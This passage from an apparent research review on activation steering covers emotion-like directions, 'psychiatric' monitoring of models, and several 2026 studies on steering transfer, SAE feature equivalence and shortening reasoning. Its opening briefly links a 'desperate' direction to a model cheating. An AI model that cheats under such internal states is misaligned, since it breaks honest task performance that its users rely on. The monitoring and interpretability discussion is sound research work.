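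Sofroniew and colleagues explain the directions without assuming that the model feels anything. Developers train a model to act like a character with human-like traits, and the model also learns abstract concepts that underlie its actions, so it may naturally develop machinery that emulates parts of human psychology. If so, the directions should have roughly human effects whether or not the model has feelings, just as a novelist who has never been desperate can write a desperate character who cheats. The resemblance to human behaviour is therefore weak evidence of feeling.

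A commentary from Stanford's Luo Lab suggests that a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention could be useful for language models. In practice, this would require only a reliable link between a direction and some unwanted behaviour. The word "psychiatric" also suggests a patient, but the steering experiments don't test whether there is one.

Suppose two researchers agree on everything that activates the "desperate" direction and everything it does, but one thinks the state is felt and the other doesn't. They will make the same predictions about every intervention, because if being felt made a difference to what the model does, that difference would already be part of the causal role. They may still disagree about whether it is acceptable to steer a model towards desperation thousands of times in an experiment. So a developer can control the state without knowing its intrinsic nature,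 although they may need to know it to decide what they should do.

### Whether control carries over to new settings

Knowing what a direction represents could still matter if a developer without that knowledge has to measure the direction's effects again in every new setting. The evidence so far suggests that this is often necessary, depending a good deal on the behaviour.

In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Zhang (2026) chooses up to eight places in a network at which to add a direction, and a strength for each, based on measured effects rather than on what any place represents. In one set of experiments, Zhang tried to change how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred the right answer to a multiple-choice question. For each question, Zhang made a second version that swapped the right option with a wrong one, and used the difference between the two versions' activations as the direction.

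Control worked well when Zhang steered each question with its own directions. Zhang set target levels of preference and adjusted the overall steering strength until the average preference came close to the target. The best selection method hit 46 of 48 targets on humanities questions and 47 of 48 on science and mathematics. When the directions were averaged over other questions, no method hit more than eight targets, and some of those had been met before any steering. In science and mathematics, increasing the strength of these averaged directions consistently raised the preference for the right answer in half of the runs and consistently lowered it in the other half.

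In a separate experiment, Zhang found that the chosen places could be reused on new questions but the complete intervention could not. Keeping the places and computing new directions and strengths achieved about 99% of the intended change, while keeping everything fixed achieved about 2%. The need to know the answers in advance limits the usefulness of the first result, because computing the new directions required a version of each question with the correct option moved.

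Zhang also measured side effects on 32 other questions, using KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities for the next word stay the same. The limit was 0.001, but the interventions for multiple-choice questions averaged between 0.11 and 0.58, and those for sentiment between 0.006 and 0.012. One of the methods for steering refusals came close, at 0.00108, but none of the refusal interventions reached its main target. The selection procedure in these runs didn't penalize side effects, so one that did might do better.

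Sentiment interventions carried over more easily, with fixed interventions achieving about 94% of the intended average change on new sentences, though this varied widely between runs. SteerEval similarly found that simple vectors could change the broad tone but not produce a particular word. One direction may be able to make many different sentences more positive, but moving a model towards the right answer requires a different change for each question.

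A feature may also depend on the particular SAE that found it. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several SAEs on the same layer of an image-processing network, changing only the random starting point. Li matched each feature with the most similar one in another SAE, removed each separately, and compared the effects on the network's output. Li counted the removals as equivalent if the squared difference between their effects was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs met this threshold, depending on the network, layer and SAE size. No pairs met it when the second SAE had random directions.

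Similar directions weren't enough to make two features equivalent. When Li kept every direction the same but shuffled which inputs activated which feature, no pair passed the test. Comparing what two features added to the activations predicted whether they would pass, and was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs. A developer could therefore check whether an uninterpreted feature had a counterpart in another SAE without naming either feature, but couldn't assume that one existed.

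*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) provides a more encouraging example from language models, using steering to shorten the reasoning they write before they answer. It targets the "Wait" sentences in which models go back over their work, often when the answer is already right. Vitenko used a pair of models that translate activations into a written explanation and back. At 35 points in one solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt, he replaced the explanation's prediction of what would come next with a prediction that the solution would continue. He then translated the original and edited explanations back into activations and averaged the differences to get one fixed direction.

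The direction came from a single competition problem but worked on many others. On a set of school-level problems, it shortened the model's output by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Vitenko also converted it for larger Qwen3 models, with up to 235 billion weights, where it shortened the output by 30–35% on another set of mathematics questions. He specified the change in words, so this isn't unlabelled control. But using the direction required no causal map, and he doesn't claim that the written explanations were necessary for finding it.

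The transfer to larger models needed a fitted conversion and a new strength for each model. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3–7 percentage points at every size, and at full strength the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at hard problems. The direction suppressed useful checks along with useless ones. A probe could predict fairly well (AUROC 0.84) whether the model was about to make a check that would correct a wrong answer. Vitenko tried two steering methods meant to spare these checks, but neither improved the balance between length and accuracy.
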